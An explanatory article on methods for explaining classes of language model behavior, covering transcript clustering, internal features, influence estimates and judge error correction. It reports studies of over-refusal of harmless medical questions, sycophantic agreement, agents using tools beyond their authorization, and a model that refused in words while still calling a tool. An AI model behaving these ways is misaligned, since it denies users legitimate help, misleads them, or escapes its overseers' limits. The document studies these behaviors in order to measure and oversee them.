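# Explaining classes of language model behavior: transcript clustering, internal features and training data influence

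## What it means to explain a class of behavior

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The rules it follows form during training rather than being written by its developers. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts example text well. Interpretability research tries to work out why a trained model behaves as it does. Many of its explanations concern a single output, and some aim to describe the full mechanism by which a network turns any input into an output. Explanations of a behavior class fall between these two. A behavior class is a set of episodes in which the model does the same kind of thing, such as refusing a request, agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, or misusing a software tool.

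One such class is the refusal of harmless medical requests. A nurse may ask about opioid use in palliative care, or a student may ask for the definition of a lethal dose of morphine. *CLINIC* (2025), a benchmark for language models in healthcare, includes instructions for writing questions like these, which are medically safe but contain words such as "overdose", "kill" or "narcotics". In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 31,920 harmless but borderline health prompts in seven categories, including drug abuse, self-harm and medical misinformation. They warn that people who are repeatedly refused may turn to less reliable sources.

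Refusals are rare on ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended questions in nine languages to four commercial models, and the highest overall refusal rate was 0.44 percent, for GPT-4o. So the question is the fairly narrow one of why an assistant that answers nearly all medical questions declines this particular range of them.

### Three levels of explanation

One way to interpret the question is to ask what caused the model to decline one particular request. Answering that requires some idea of what happens inside the network. As the model reads a prompt, it holds a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer of the network in turn reads this list and adds something to it. Researchers call the running list the residual stream, and the numbers at any point inside the network its activations. At the token "dose", for instance, the list may at first hold little more than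 the word's identity. Later layers add information from the surrounding text, such as that the dose is of morphine and that the user wants to know when it becomes lethal. The list at the last token of the prompt determines what the model writes next.

An attribution graph is a partial map of this process for one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them take part in several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and a person can often describe one after reading the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects later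 features and the next token, discard the weak connections, and group related features by hand. The resulting graph describes the substitute, so they then suppress some of the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

One of their prompts asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. The model refused, and the team traced the refusal back from the first word of "I apologize". Another prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which would fit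 a gallbladder problem instead.

For the morphine question, a graph might run from "lethal" and "dose" to a feature for poisoning, then to a feature for harmful requests, and then to the apology. That would explain this reply but might not explain the next one. Claude 3.5 Haiku also began with "I apologize" when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, but the cause there was a set of "can't answer" features. These are active by default, and features for familiar people normally suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To say something about refusals in general, they had to make graphs for 200 harmful prompts and rank the features by their average influence, which is a different kind of inquiry from explaining a single reply.

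That inquiry is about what separates the declined requests from the answered ones, and where the difference came from. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of explanation for refusals of harmless requests in general. Developers fine-tune assistants on harmful requests paired with refusals. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. But harmful requests also have harmless parts, and training can tie those to refusal too. For example, someone who asks for help making a fake testimonial video writes "can you help me" and mentions creating a video, and the model can learn to associate those words with refusal along with the fraud.

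To test the idea, Xue and colleagues had another model remove the harmful content from the training requests and keep the rest, so that a question about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They measured how often the fine-tuned models refused these cleaned-up requests. They also checked whether, among other harmless requests, the ones a model refused had activations closer to those of the cleaned-up requests than the ones it answered did. Applied to medicine, the explanation would be that a model refuses "define the lethal dose of morphine" because the request shares nearly everything except intent with a would-be poisoner's request in the training data. This is only a guess about any given assistant, since the experiments used small open models and no special medical data. Still, it covers a whole range of requests, including new ones, and points to something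 a developer could change.

The most demanding answer would be the complete computation, every step from the words of any request to the words of the reply. Researchers have achieved something like this for very small networks. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite the case of modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. People would add and then subtract twelve. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small network trained on this task had learned a method based on waves. For a clock with p hours, it represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/p, so that the number becomes a position on a circle. It then combines two numbers through the identity

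cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine, and gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest when c is the correct sum on the clock. By using several values of w at once, the network makes the right answer stand out from near misses. Anyone who knows the method can work out what the network will do with every pair of numbers.

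An account of medical refusals in that style would have to cover every phrasing of every request. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that faithfully describing even fairly simple replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to require an overwhelmingly large causal graph.

An explanation that leaves out the mechanism can still be valuable in its own right. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cash register. It performs addition, it may use decimal or binary numerals, and its parts may be gears or silicon. Knowing that it adds is useful to a shopkeeper who knows nothing about the rest. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) similarly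 argues that no level of description is privileged and that the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. Whether a class-level explanation is enough for overseeing a model is disputed.

### Patterns and examples

Explaining a class of behavior depends on identifying a pattern, which is easy to confuse with a collection of examples. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang et al., 2026) defines a behavioral pattern as a predictive relationship between inputs and outputs, as opposed to a set of noteworthy instances, and summarizes this as the difference between failure modes and failure cases. For example, "The assistant refused to define the lethal dose of morphine" describes a failure case, while "The assistant refuses more than half of all harmless questions that contain the word *lethal*" is a claim about a failure mode, which could be disproved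 by testing new questions.

Finding what predicts a behavior requires comparing the episodes that show it with a contrast set of episodes that don't. Suppose a reviewer has the transcripts of 1,000 harmless medical conversations, a transcript being the full record of a conversation or agent run, and the assistant refused in 40 of them. The other 960 are the contrast set. The word "dose" appears in 30 of the refusals and 720 of the answered conversations. The refusal rate is 4 percent with or without the word, so it doesn't help predict refusals. The word "lethal" appears in only 12 of the refusals, but in just 8 of the answered conversations. The assistant refused in 60 percent of the conversations containing it and about 3 percent of the rest, so "lethal" is the better predictor. A reviewer who read only the refusals would see "dose" more often and could not tell this.

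Even "lethal" might be a coincidence, since a reviewer who tries enough words will find one that fits. Checking the rule on held-out data, meaning examples that weren't used to form it, guards against this. Madras and colleagues state this concern as a formal statistical problem.

Single refusals are also unstable. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) studies small changes in wording that preserve a request's meaning but flip a model from answering to refusing. An assistant also usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a prompt on one occasion and refuse it on another. A striking refusal may therefore be due to chance. A pattern of refusal predicts a rate over many requests and replies.

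### Three questions about a class

Once there is a class to work on, an explanation of it can address three separate questions, and researchers have a different family of methods for each:

- Which episodes belong together? Researchers answer this by clustering transcripts.
- What inside the model goes with them? This is the work of feature analysis, the search for activations that differ between episodes with the behavior and episodes without it.
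- Which training data produced them? Influence functions give estimates of this.

Clustering means sorting items into groups by similarity. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) describes a typical procedure for comparing two models. A language model describes how the two models' replies to each prompt differ. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and groups the lists that are close together. A language model then summarizes each group in a sentence. Applied to medical refusals, the same steps might produce one group about fatal doses, another about caring for suicidal patients and a third about patients' records. These groups are only proposals, because requests that look alike can be grouped together even when the model declines them for different reasons.

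To look for those reasons inside the model, a researcher can treat each activation as a point in space and look for a direction associated with some property. The simplest method is the difference in means, which subtracts one group's average activation from another's. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and the average was (5, 1, 2) over declined requests and (2, 1, 6) over answered ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3, 0, −4). The researcher can then measure how far along this direction a new request's activation lies, and predict a refusal if it is near the declined group.

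The result depends heavily on the contrast set. If all the declined requests concern drugs and all the answered ones concern diet, the arrow may stand for drugs and have little to do with refusal. To guard against this, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, compare two versions of the same prompt, one with a word such as "bomb" appended and the other with a neutral word of the same length, such as "garden". They subtract one version from the other, which cancels out whatever the two share, and average the differences over many prompts and word pairs.

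A difference in means requires someone to have labelled the episodes already. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few arrows from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here b is a constant, the v's are the dictionary's arrows and the f's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero for any one token. The SAE is trained to reproduce the activation accurately while using few arrows. Each unit of the dictionary is an SAE feature. One feature might be active on mentions of poison and another on polite requests. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how features are named. A language model reads sample texts on which a feature is active to different degrees and writes a short description. A correlation score then measures how well activations simulated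 from the description match the real ones. If a feature is active much more often on declined requests than on answered ones, it is a candidate for what distinguishes the two groups.

It is still only a candidate, because a feature for morphine could be active in most of the declined requests without causing the refusals. Researchers test for causation by intervening on the model. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. In the three-number example, adding (3, 0, −4) to the average answered request, (2, 1, 6), gives the average declined one, (5, 1, 2), and researchers check whether the model now refuses. Ablation removes a direction, feature or connection to see what the model does without it. Any large enough disturbance can change what a model writes, so Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita compare their direction with random ones of the same size.

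None of this identifies the training examples responsible. The direct method would be to delete an example, retrain the model and look for a change, but this is impractical for millions of examples. An influence function instead uses a formula to estimate how much a behavior would change if one training example had carried slightly more weight. For example, it could estimate how much extra weight on a poisoner's request paired with a refusal would change the probability of refusing the palliative care question. Adding up each training example's estimates over many declined requests gives a ranking of the examples by their influence on the class as a whole.

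Searching the training data by topic would take less computation, but it can miss the cause. Emergent misalignment is a clear example. Jan Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 for broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Kempf and colleagues studied several models, including a version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, fine-tuned on risky financial advice. If such a model began to give dangerous answers about medication, a search of the fine-tuning data for medical examples would find none, because the examples responsible would be about money.

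## Defining the class and counting its members

The reviewer with 1,000 medical conversations had to decide which 40 were refusals before comparing anything. That decision can be difficult. If a student asks for the lethal dose of morphine and the assistant replies with advice on safe storage and a helpline number, one reader may call the reply a refusal and another an answer. An explanation that fits one reader's class may then not fit the other's. An operational definition is a written rule precise enough that people who apply it separately mostly give the same labels.

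### What a definition has to settle

A definition needs a unit, the thing that receives the label. It can be a single reply, one step in the work of an agent (a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools), or a whole run. The choice greatly affects the count. If an agent misuses a tool in 2 percent of its steps, and the steps are independent, then about 64 percent of its 50-step runs contain at least one misuse. Running each task several times has a similar effect. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the share of runs with a violation from the share of tasks on which at least one run had a violation. The second figure tends to rise with the number of runs per task.

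The inclusion rule states what an episode must contain to count. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges a refusal by whether the reply delivers what the user requested, regardless of what the model announces, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or do the reverse.

The class definition needs rules for borderline cases. Under the written criteria in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a vague reply with no substance is a refusal, a disclaimer followed by the requested content is compliance, and a reply that only asks for clarification is ambiguous. Partial refusals are especially hard to classify. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators agreed on only 49 percent of them, and automatic classification found 42 percent.

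The last choice is the contrast set, which should resemble the class in everything except the behavior. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses prompts in groups of four. Each group has one prompt about something fictional, which a model should decline for lack of knowledge, and one about something sensitive, which it should decline for safety. Each of these is paired with an answerable prompt that matches it in topic and wording. The researchers began with 269 groups and kept the 213 in which all six of their models refused and answered as intended.

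To measure whether two people label alike, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people each label 5 percent of transcripts as refusals and agree on 95 percent of all transcripts. Random labelling at those rates would give 90.5 percent agreement (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95), so kappa is only 0.47.

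### Refusal

Models refuse for several reasons. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals in public training data into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" refusals cover matters such as privacy and illegal acts. "Cannot" refusals cover missing abilities, such as drawing an image, and missing information, such as an event after the model's training or a file that the user forgot to attach. Because the categories overlap, the paper lets one refusal carry several labels. For example, a text-only model asked for a gruesome picture has both kinds of reason to decline.

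One workable definition counts a reply as a refusal if it withholds what the user requested, whatever reason it gives. The reason is then labeled separately, and partial delivery is its own class. Published criteria still differ on some cases, such as a request to fix a program that the user never pasted in. Von Recum and colleagues would put this request under "missing information", while under the criteria in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a reply asking for the code would be ambiguous.

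The definition should also specify whose behavior it describes. When Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, a safety filter blocked 2 percent of the requests and the user got an error message. An explanation of the model's behavior has to leave out these blocked requests, because the model wrote nothing.

Identifying over-refusal requires a second label for whether the request was harmless. Von Recum and colleagues distinguish whether a refusal occurred from whether it should have, which depends on ethical, cultural and legal judgment. It is safer for people to label the request before they see the reply, since a stern refusal can make an innocent question look suspicious.

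### Sycophantic agreement

A model that agrees with a user's mistake may lack the correct information. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as agreement with a user's incorrect claim, and it rules out ignorance by counting a case only if the model answers correctly when the question is neutral. For example, agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia counts only if the model answers "Canberra" when the user offers no opinion.

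One correct answer might be a lucky guess, particularly on a multiple-choice question, so *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the researchers swap the answer options. The sycophancy rate is the share of these questions on which at least one wrong opinion from the user changes the answer. This counts sycophancy generously, since trying more wrong opinions can only raise the rate. The test of knowledge is strict and can leave few usable examples. For Gemma-2-9B-it, only 12 remained in the condition where the user pushed back.

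Questions of taste or politics have no y\*. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) covers them by counting any endorsement of the user's opinion, regardless of accuracy. This definition includes many more conversations, but it also counts responses in which the model would have expressed the same view if the user hadn't stated an opinion.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition between these two. A reply is sycophantic if the user signals a belief or preference, the reply moves toward it, and the move makes the reply less truthful, balanced or appropriately critical. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that an advisor is overreacting and that a paper's introduction is already clear enough. Praising the introduction's strengths and suggesting another check is acceptable, but declaring it ready and dismissing the advisor is sycophantic.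 Three people applied the definition to 48 items. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.67 on the final label but only 0.46 on whether the user had signaled a belief or preference, which seems the easiest part to judge.

The narrow definition is best for explaining a mechanism because it rules out ignorance as an alternative explanation. Its natural contrast set is the questions where the model knew the right answer and kept it after the user offered a wrong opinion.

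The measured rate of a behavior also depends on how the prompts are framed. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users on 93 percent of the sycophancy prompts when they were framed as casual talk with a friend, but on only 5 percent with neutral framing and 2 percent with expert framing. A definition of the class that omitted the framing would leave out most of what determined these rates.

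### Tool misuse

A transcript shows which tools an agent called, but it may not show whether the agent was authorized to call them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a cooking assistant with access to medical records. When a user asks for recipes, the assistant checks the user's records for dietary restrictions. The same lookup would be proper if the user had asked for medical advice. Misuse means using a permitted capability in an unauthorized context or for an unauthorized purpose, so a reviewer needs a record of what was authorized.

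Cao and colleagues define this boundary by the data the agent may read, the tools it may use, the task it may pursue and how long it may continue. Their benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. For example, an agent drafting an email might have the contact record it needs but search a manager's mailbox for more detail. Each task comes with a list of violating calls, and a program checks the agent's calls against it by tool name and arguments. This check needs no judgment once the list exists, but it misses any violation not on the list.

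The more capable models that Cao and colleagues tested violated a boundary in 43 to 61 percent of runs. They designed the tasks to tempt models into violations, so these figures don't estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use. For 86 percent of the tasks they analyzed, at least one run succeeded without a violation, so most of the violations were probably avoidable.

A stricter standard is the smallest set of tools that could satisfy the request. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) treats everything beyond that set as excess. For example, "check my balance" needs one call, so an agent that also fetches recent transactions has exceeded the minimal set. Two annotators, working separately on 240 requests, agreed on that set with a kappa of 0.91. The paper distinguishes this standard from what the user would have wanted and from what the deployment's rules allow. The extra call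 might be both welcome and permitted, and it would then be odd to call it misuse. For oversight, the relevant standard is the deployment's rules.

Runs with misuse are better compared with runs that completed the same task within their permissions than with idle runs. An agent that does very little has few chances to misuse anything, so a comparison with idle runs would mostly show how active runs differ from inactive ones. For example, Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest violation rate in the study by Cao and colleagues, at 3 percent, but it completed only 27 percent of its tasks.

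### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can refuse a request and misuse a tool in the same episode. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The A-R Behavioral Space*, measured acting and refusing separately. They gave four models a simulated computer system with tools for reading files, writing files and running Python code. The 100 prompts were 10 ordinary administrative tasks, 30 openly malicious ones and 60 in between. The Action Rate is the percentage of prompts that led to a valid tool call, and the Refusal Signal is the percentage that led to an explicit refusal.

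When Llama 3.1 responded directly, without a planning step, it refused all 30 malicious prompts but still made a tool call on one of them. This can happen because the software around a model runs any correctly formatted tool call, and a written refusal doesn't necessarily stop it. The experiment also allowed two turns per prompt, so a model could refuse in one and act in the other. One case in 30 is too little evidence to estimate how common this is, but it shows that finding a refusal in the text can't replace checking the tool log.

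Yu and colleagues also report a Divergence score for mismatches between acting and refusing, but the same score can reflect different behavior. Mistral scored 20 percent on the ordinary tasks although it never refused one, probably because it neither acted nor refused on two of the ten. Reviewers therefore need to distinguish four outcomes: acted only, refused only, both, and neither. An agent's response counts as a successful refusal only if it refused and did not take the requested action.

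### A vocabulary for agent behavior

Agents also plan, search, test and give up, and researchers have tended to invent new labels for these activities in each study. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, built a shared taxonomy called Act-ONOMY. They collected descriptions of agent behavior from peer-reviewed papers, and a language model suggested a category for each. Six of the researchers then accepted, renamed, replaced or discarded the suggestions. After they removed off-topic papers, 565 descriptions from 20 papers remained. Act-ONOMY has 10 actions, such as planning and executing, which divide into 46 sub-actions and then 120 finer categories.

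Two researchers labelling the same sentences at first reached a kappa of 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for sub-actions. They spent about an hour and a half discussing unclear definitions and wrote explicit rules for telling the categories apart. On 20 new sentences, kappa rose to 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. The sample is small, but the gain suggests that much of the disagreement came from the wording of the definitions.

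Records of real runs are messier than sentences in papers, and human agreement on 90 quotations from real runs was 0.81 for actions, 0.44 for sub-actions and 0.27 for the fine categories. Three language models agreed with one another much more on the fine categories, at about 0.65 to 0.68. But when Gao and colleagues compared the models with human labels on 36 quotations, the kappas for those categories were only 0.27 to 0.33. Agreement among models may reflect shared labelling tendencies, so it can't replace a comparison with people. Act-ONOMY can currently support claims such as "this agent spends more of its steps executing than reasoning", but someone needs to read the episodes to support a claim that rests on one of the 120 fine categories.

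### Rubrics and judges

People can't read tens of thousands of transcripts, so researchers give the definition of the class to a judge, which is a language model or classifier that labels transcripts using a written rubric. The refusal rubric in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) defines refusal in a sentence, lists examples that do and don't count, and requires a quotation or brief reason for each true-or-false label, so that a reviewer can see why a label went wrong. Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, helps users refine vague words such as "cheating" into similar rubrics.

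The judge then needs to be tested against human labels. Two people label a random sample separately, settle their disagreements and compare the result with the judge's labels. None of the sample should appear as an example in the rubric. The comparison gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of true members of the class that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of non-members that it leaves unflagged.

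*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports such a test on 200 replies from 32 models. Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" had a specificity of 96 percent but a sensitivity of only 56 percent, missing 41 of the 94 refusals. A language model fine-tuned to judge refusals had a sensitivity of 93 percent and a specificity of 88 percent. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), phrase matching instead produced a higher refusal rate than human labels did.

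Each label in a rubric needs its own check, because a judge may be reliable on one and weak on another. The judge in *Blind Refusal* (2026) agreed well with two reviewers on whether a model helped, deflected or refused, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.93. The kappas fell to 0.56 and 0.50 on whether a request involved some independent harm, because the judge found harm too readily.

### From flags to a true rate

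Even a good judge can produce a mostly wrong set of flags when the behavior is rare. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, and flags 800 of 10,000 transcripts as refusals. If θ is the true share of refusals, then

flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

0.08 = 0.90θ + 0.05(1 − θ)

Rearranging gives

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 ≈ 0.035

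So the true rate is about 3.5 percent, not 8 percent. This correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from epidemiology. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language model judges. The expected counts are as follows:

| | Refusals | Other replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 318 | 482 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 9,165 | 9,200 |
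| Total | 353 | 9,647 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about nearly 95 percent of the transcripts, yet 60 percent of its flags are false, because non-refusals are so common that 5 percent of them outnumber the real refusals. The share of false flags grows as the class gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 violates a policy, about half of a judge's flags will be false even if it wrongly flags only one harmless item in 1,000.

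For common behaviors, false positives and missed cases can nearly cancel in the count. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) corrects for both in a search for security flaws in agent add-ons, and the rate moves only from 26.1 to 26.5 percent. But the same error rates imply that about one flag in six was false. A class can therefore have an accurate count and still include many wrong members, which matters when the aim is to explain those members.

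The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. Suppose the 95 percent specificity came from 200 human-labelled replies that were not refusals. The usual margin of error would put the true specificity between about 92 and 98 percent. At 92 percent, false flags would account for all 800, and the estimated refusal rate would be zero. At 98 percent, the estimate would be nearly 7 percent. The results are even less informative when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that caught roughly a fifth of known kinds of defect, and points out that the judge's flag rate of zero on one set of conversations could not put any limit on the true rate.

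A judge's error rates may also differ between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on one model and 0.09 on the other. Using the same correction for both models can even reverse which one appears better, so comparing models requires human labels for each.

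### What false flags do to an explanation

Suppose a researcher takes the 800 flagged transcripts as "the refusals" and looks for a difference in means. About 40 percent of the flagged average comes from real refusals and 60 percent from false flags, so the result is roughly

0.4 × (refusals − unflagged) + 0.6 × (false flags − unflagged)

where each word stands for the average activation of that group. If the judge's mistakes were random, the second term would be close to zero. The direction would be about right, only shorter and noisier. But mistakes usually have something in common. If the judge tends to flag answers that open with a safety warning, then the larger term points toward safety warnings, and the supposed refusal direction is mostly a warning direction.

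The other methods have the same problem: they would lead the researcher to explain the judge's errors rather than the model's refusals. Clustering could produce a large, well-defined group of answers with warnings, which a reviewer might report as the main type of refusal. Influence functions would add up scores over 482 episodes in which the model did not refuse, and could give a high rank to the training examples that taught it to give warnings.

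Comparing how often the judge flags different kinds of request is safer if its error rates are the same for each kind. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a work on drug discovery, shows that when a classifier has the same error rates in two groups, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the example this factor is 0.85, so true refusal rates of 60 percent with the word "lethal" and 3 percent without it would appear as 56 and about 8 percent, which is still a clear difference. The error rates would not be the same if the judge itself reacted to the word. If its specificity fell to 60 percent on requests containing "lethal", it would flag 40 percent of them even if the model answered every one.

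The simplest remedy is for people to read all 800 flagged transcripts, which is far less work than reading all 10,000, and keep the roughly 318 real refusals. The 35 missed refusals are harder to recover, since a random sample of 500 unflagged transcripts would contain only about two. If those 35 are mostly polite deflections, any explanation based on the other 318 will omit that kind of refusal.

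## Grouping transcripts into kinds of episode, with tool misuse as the case

Suppose a developer has 3,000 agent runs, and people have confirmed that the agent misused a tool in every one. The class may still contain several kinds of episode. The agent may have searched a mailbox it had no reason to open in some runs and deleted files without asking in others. If these have separate causes, an explanation of the average run might fit none of them. Reading every run closely is impractical, since a single coding session can contain more than fifty tool calls. Clustering can divide the class into initial groups, but the groups depend on which aspect of each transcript the developer chooses to describe.

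### From transcripts to named groups

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn what people use its Claude models for without having staff read their conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

The analyst first picks a question to ask about every conversation, such as "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" A small language model answers it for each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other private details. The later steps group these answers, not the conversations, so details the question doesn't cover tend to be lost. For example, if Claude helped one user with a tax form and refused to help another with the same form, the answers would probably be nearly the same.

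A second model then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The embedding model affects the result because it determines how far apart two differently worded answers are.

Clio groups the embeddings with a standard algorithm called k-means, in which the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm starts with k provisional centers and assigns every embedding to the nearest one. It moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It is trying to minimize

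total = sum over all points of (distance from the point to its group's center)²

Suppose each embedding were a single number, and six of them were 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 15. With k = 2, the best groups are {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 15}. Their centers are 2 and 12, and the total is 2 + 14 = 16. With k = 3, the 15 gets its own group and the total falls to 2.5. With k = 6, it is zero. The best possible total never rises as k increases, so the analyst can't use it to determine how many kinds of conversation there are.

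Tamkin and colleagues use a larger k for larger datasets, sometimes many thousands. They don't publish the exact values because these could help people who coordinate abuse keep it too small to form its own cluster. They also describe conversation types as a continuum rather than well-separated clumps, so a boundary between two clusters may separate nearly identical conversations.

Next, a larger model names each cluster. It reads 50 random answers from the cluster and the 50 answers outside it closest to the cluster's center. It then writes a summary and a short name that should fit the first set but not the second.

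Clio can produce thousands of clusters, so it arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the cluster names and descriptions and uses k-means again to form neighborhoods of about 40 clusters. The model proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to a parent category and renames the parents to fit their contents. The top level can become very general. In one example, a question about concepts that are "epistemologically real" and a question about reducing a graphics processor's workload were both placed under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

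In the last step, a model audits the cluster summaries for privacy, not accuracy, and removes any that contain private information. Clio also drops clusters with too few users or conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at about $49.

### How well the groups match known topics

Tamkin and colleagues checked the individual steps by having people review samples of the output. The reviewers judged 96 percent of 200 summaries accurate and found that, on average, about 3 percent of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

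The researchers also tested the whole pipeline on conversations with known topics. They chose 20 categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio first grouped these into its own low-level clusters, then was given the 20 categories and assigned each cluster to one of them. It placed 94 percent of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, in 18 categories, accuracy was 84 percent. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to Claude's evasiveness about such topics and partly to overlap between categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

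These results show that the low-level clusters rarely mix topics, but not that Clio would discover the same 20 categories without help. When it built the whole hierarchy itself, most of the groups were sensible, but it put a significant share of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

The tests also covered only what the conversations were about, whereas tool misuse is a judgment about what the model did. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing the 2024 accuracy figures for clusters based on judgments of model behavior.

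Software logs are a better check for some kinds of behavior. Anthropic compared a model's labels for sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with automatic records of file changes. More than 90 percent of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code had changed code. Logs are less useful for identifying tool misuse, because misuse also depends on what the agent was authorized to do.

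### What Anthropic has used clustering for

Clustering can reveal misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues report a case in which many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but together they formed a large cluster. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them.

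Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. A model scored how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with how often the classifiers flagged its conversations. Where the two disagreed, the classifiers might be wrong. For example, the classifiers had wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

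Anthropic has since published broader studies of how people use Claude. One, described in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), used anonymized usage data and found that people used AI more as a collaborator than as an autonomous helper. In 2026 Anthropic gave researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR access to results from the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Each group chose its own questions and received groupings of roughly 250,000 conversations, but did not see the conversations themselves.

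Anthropic's guidance for these groups lists several ways to misread a cluster. One problem is a question that requires an answer about every conversation. If the question is about the user's attitude to running, the model may label someone who asks for book recommendations as preferring to sit still. If the question is what the assistant did wrong, the model will report a fault in every conversation, including the many where nothing went wrong. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations. It removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that misleading wording had distorted them.

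The names can also be too harsh. The naming prompt slightly favors names that clearly describe harmful behavior, so that analysts don't overlook real harm. A cluster of conversations in which the assistant agreed with the user may therefore be named "uncritical sycophancy". A developer who sees a cluster called "unauthorized data access" should read some of its conversations before trusting the name.

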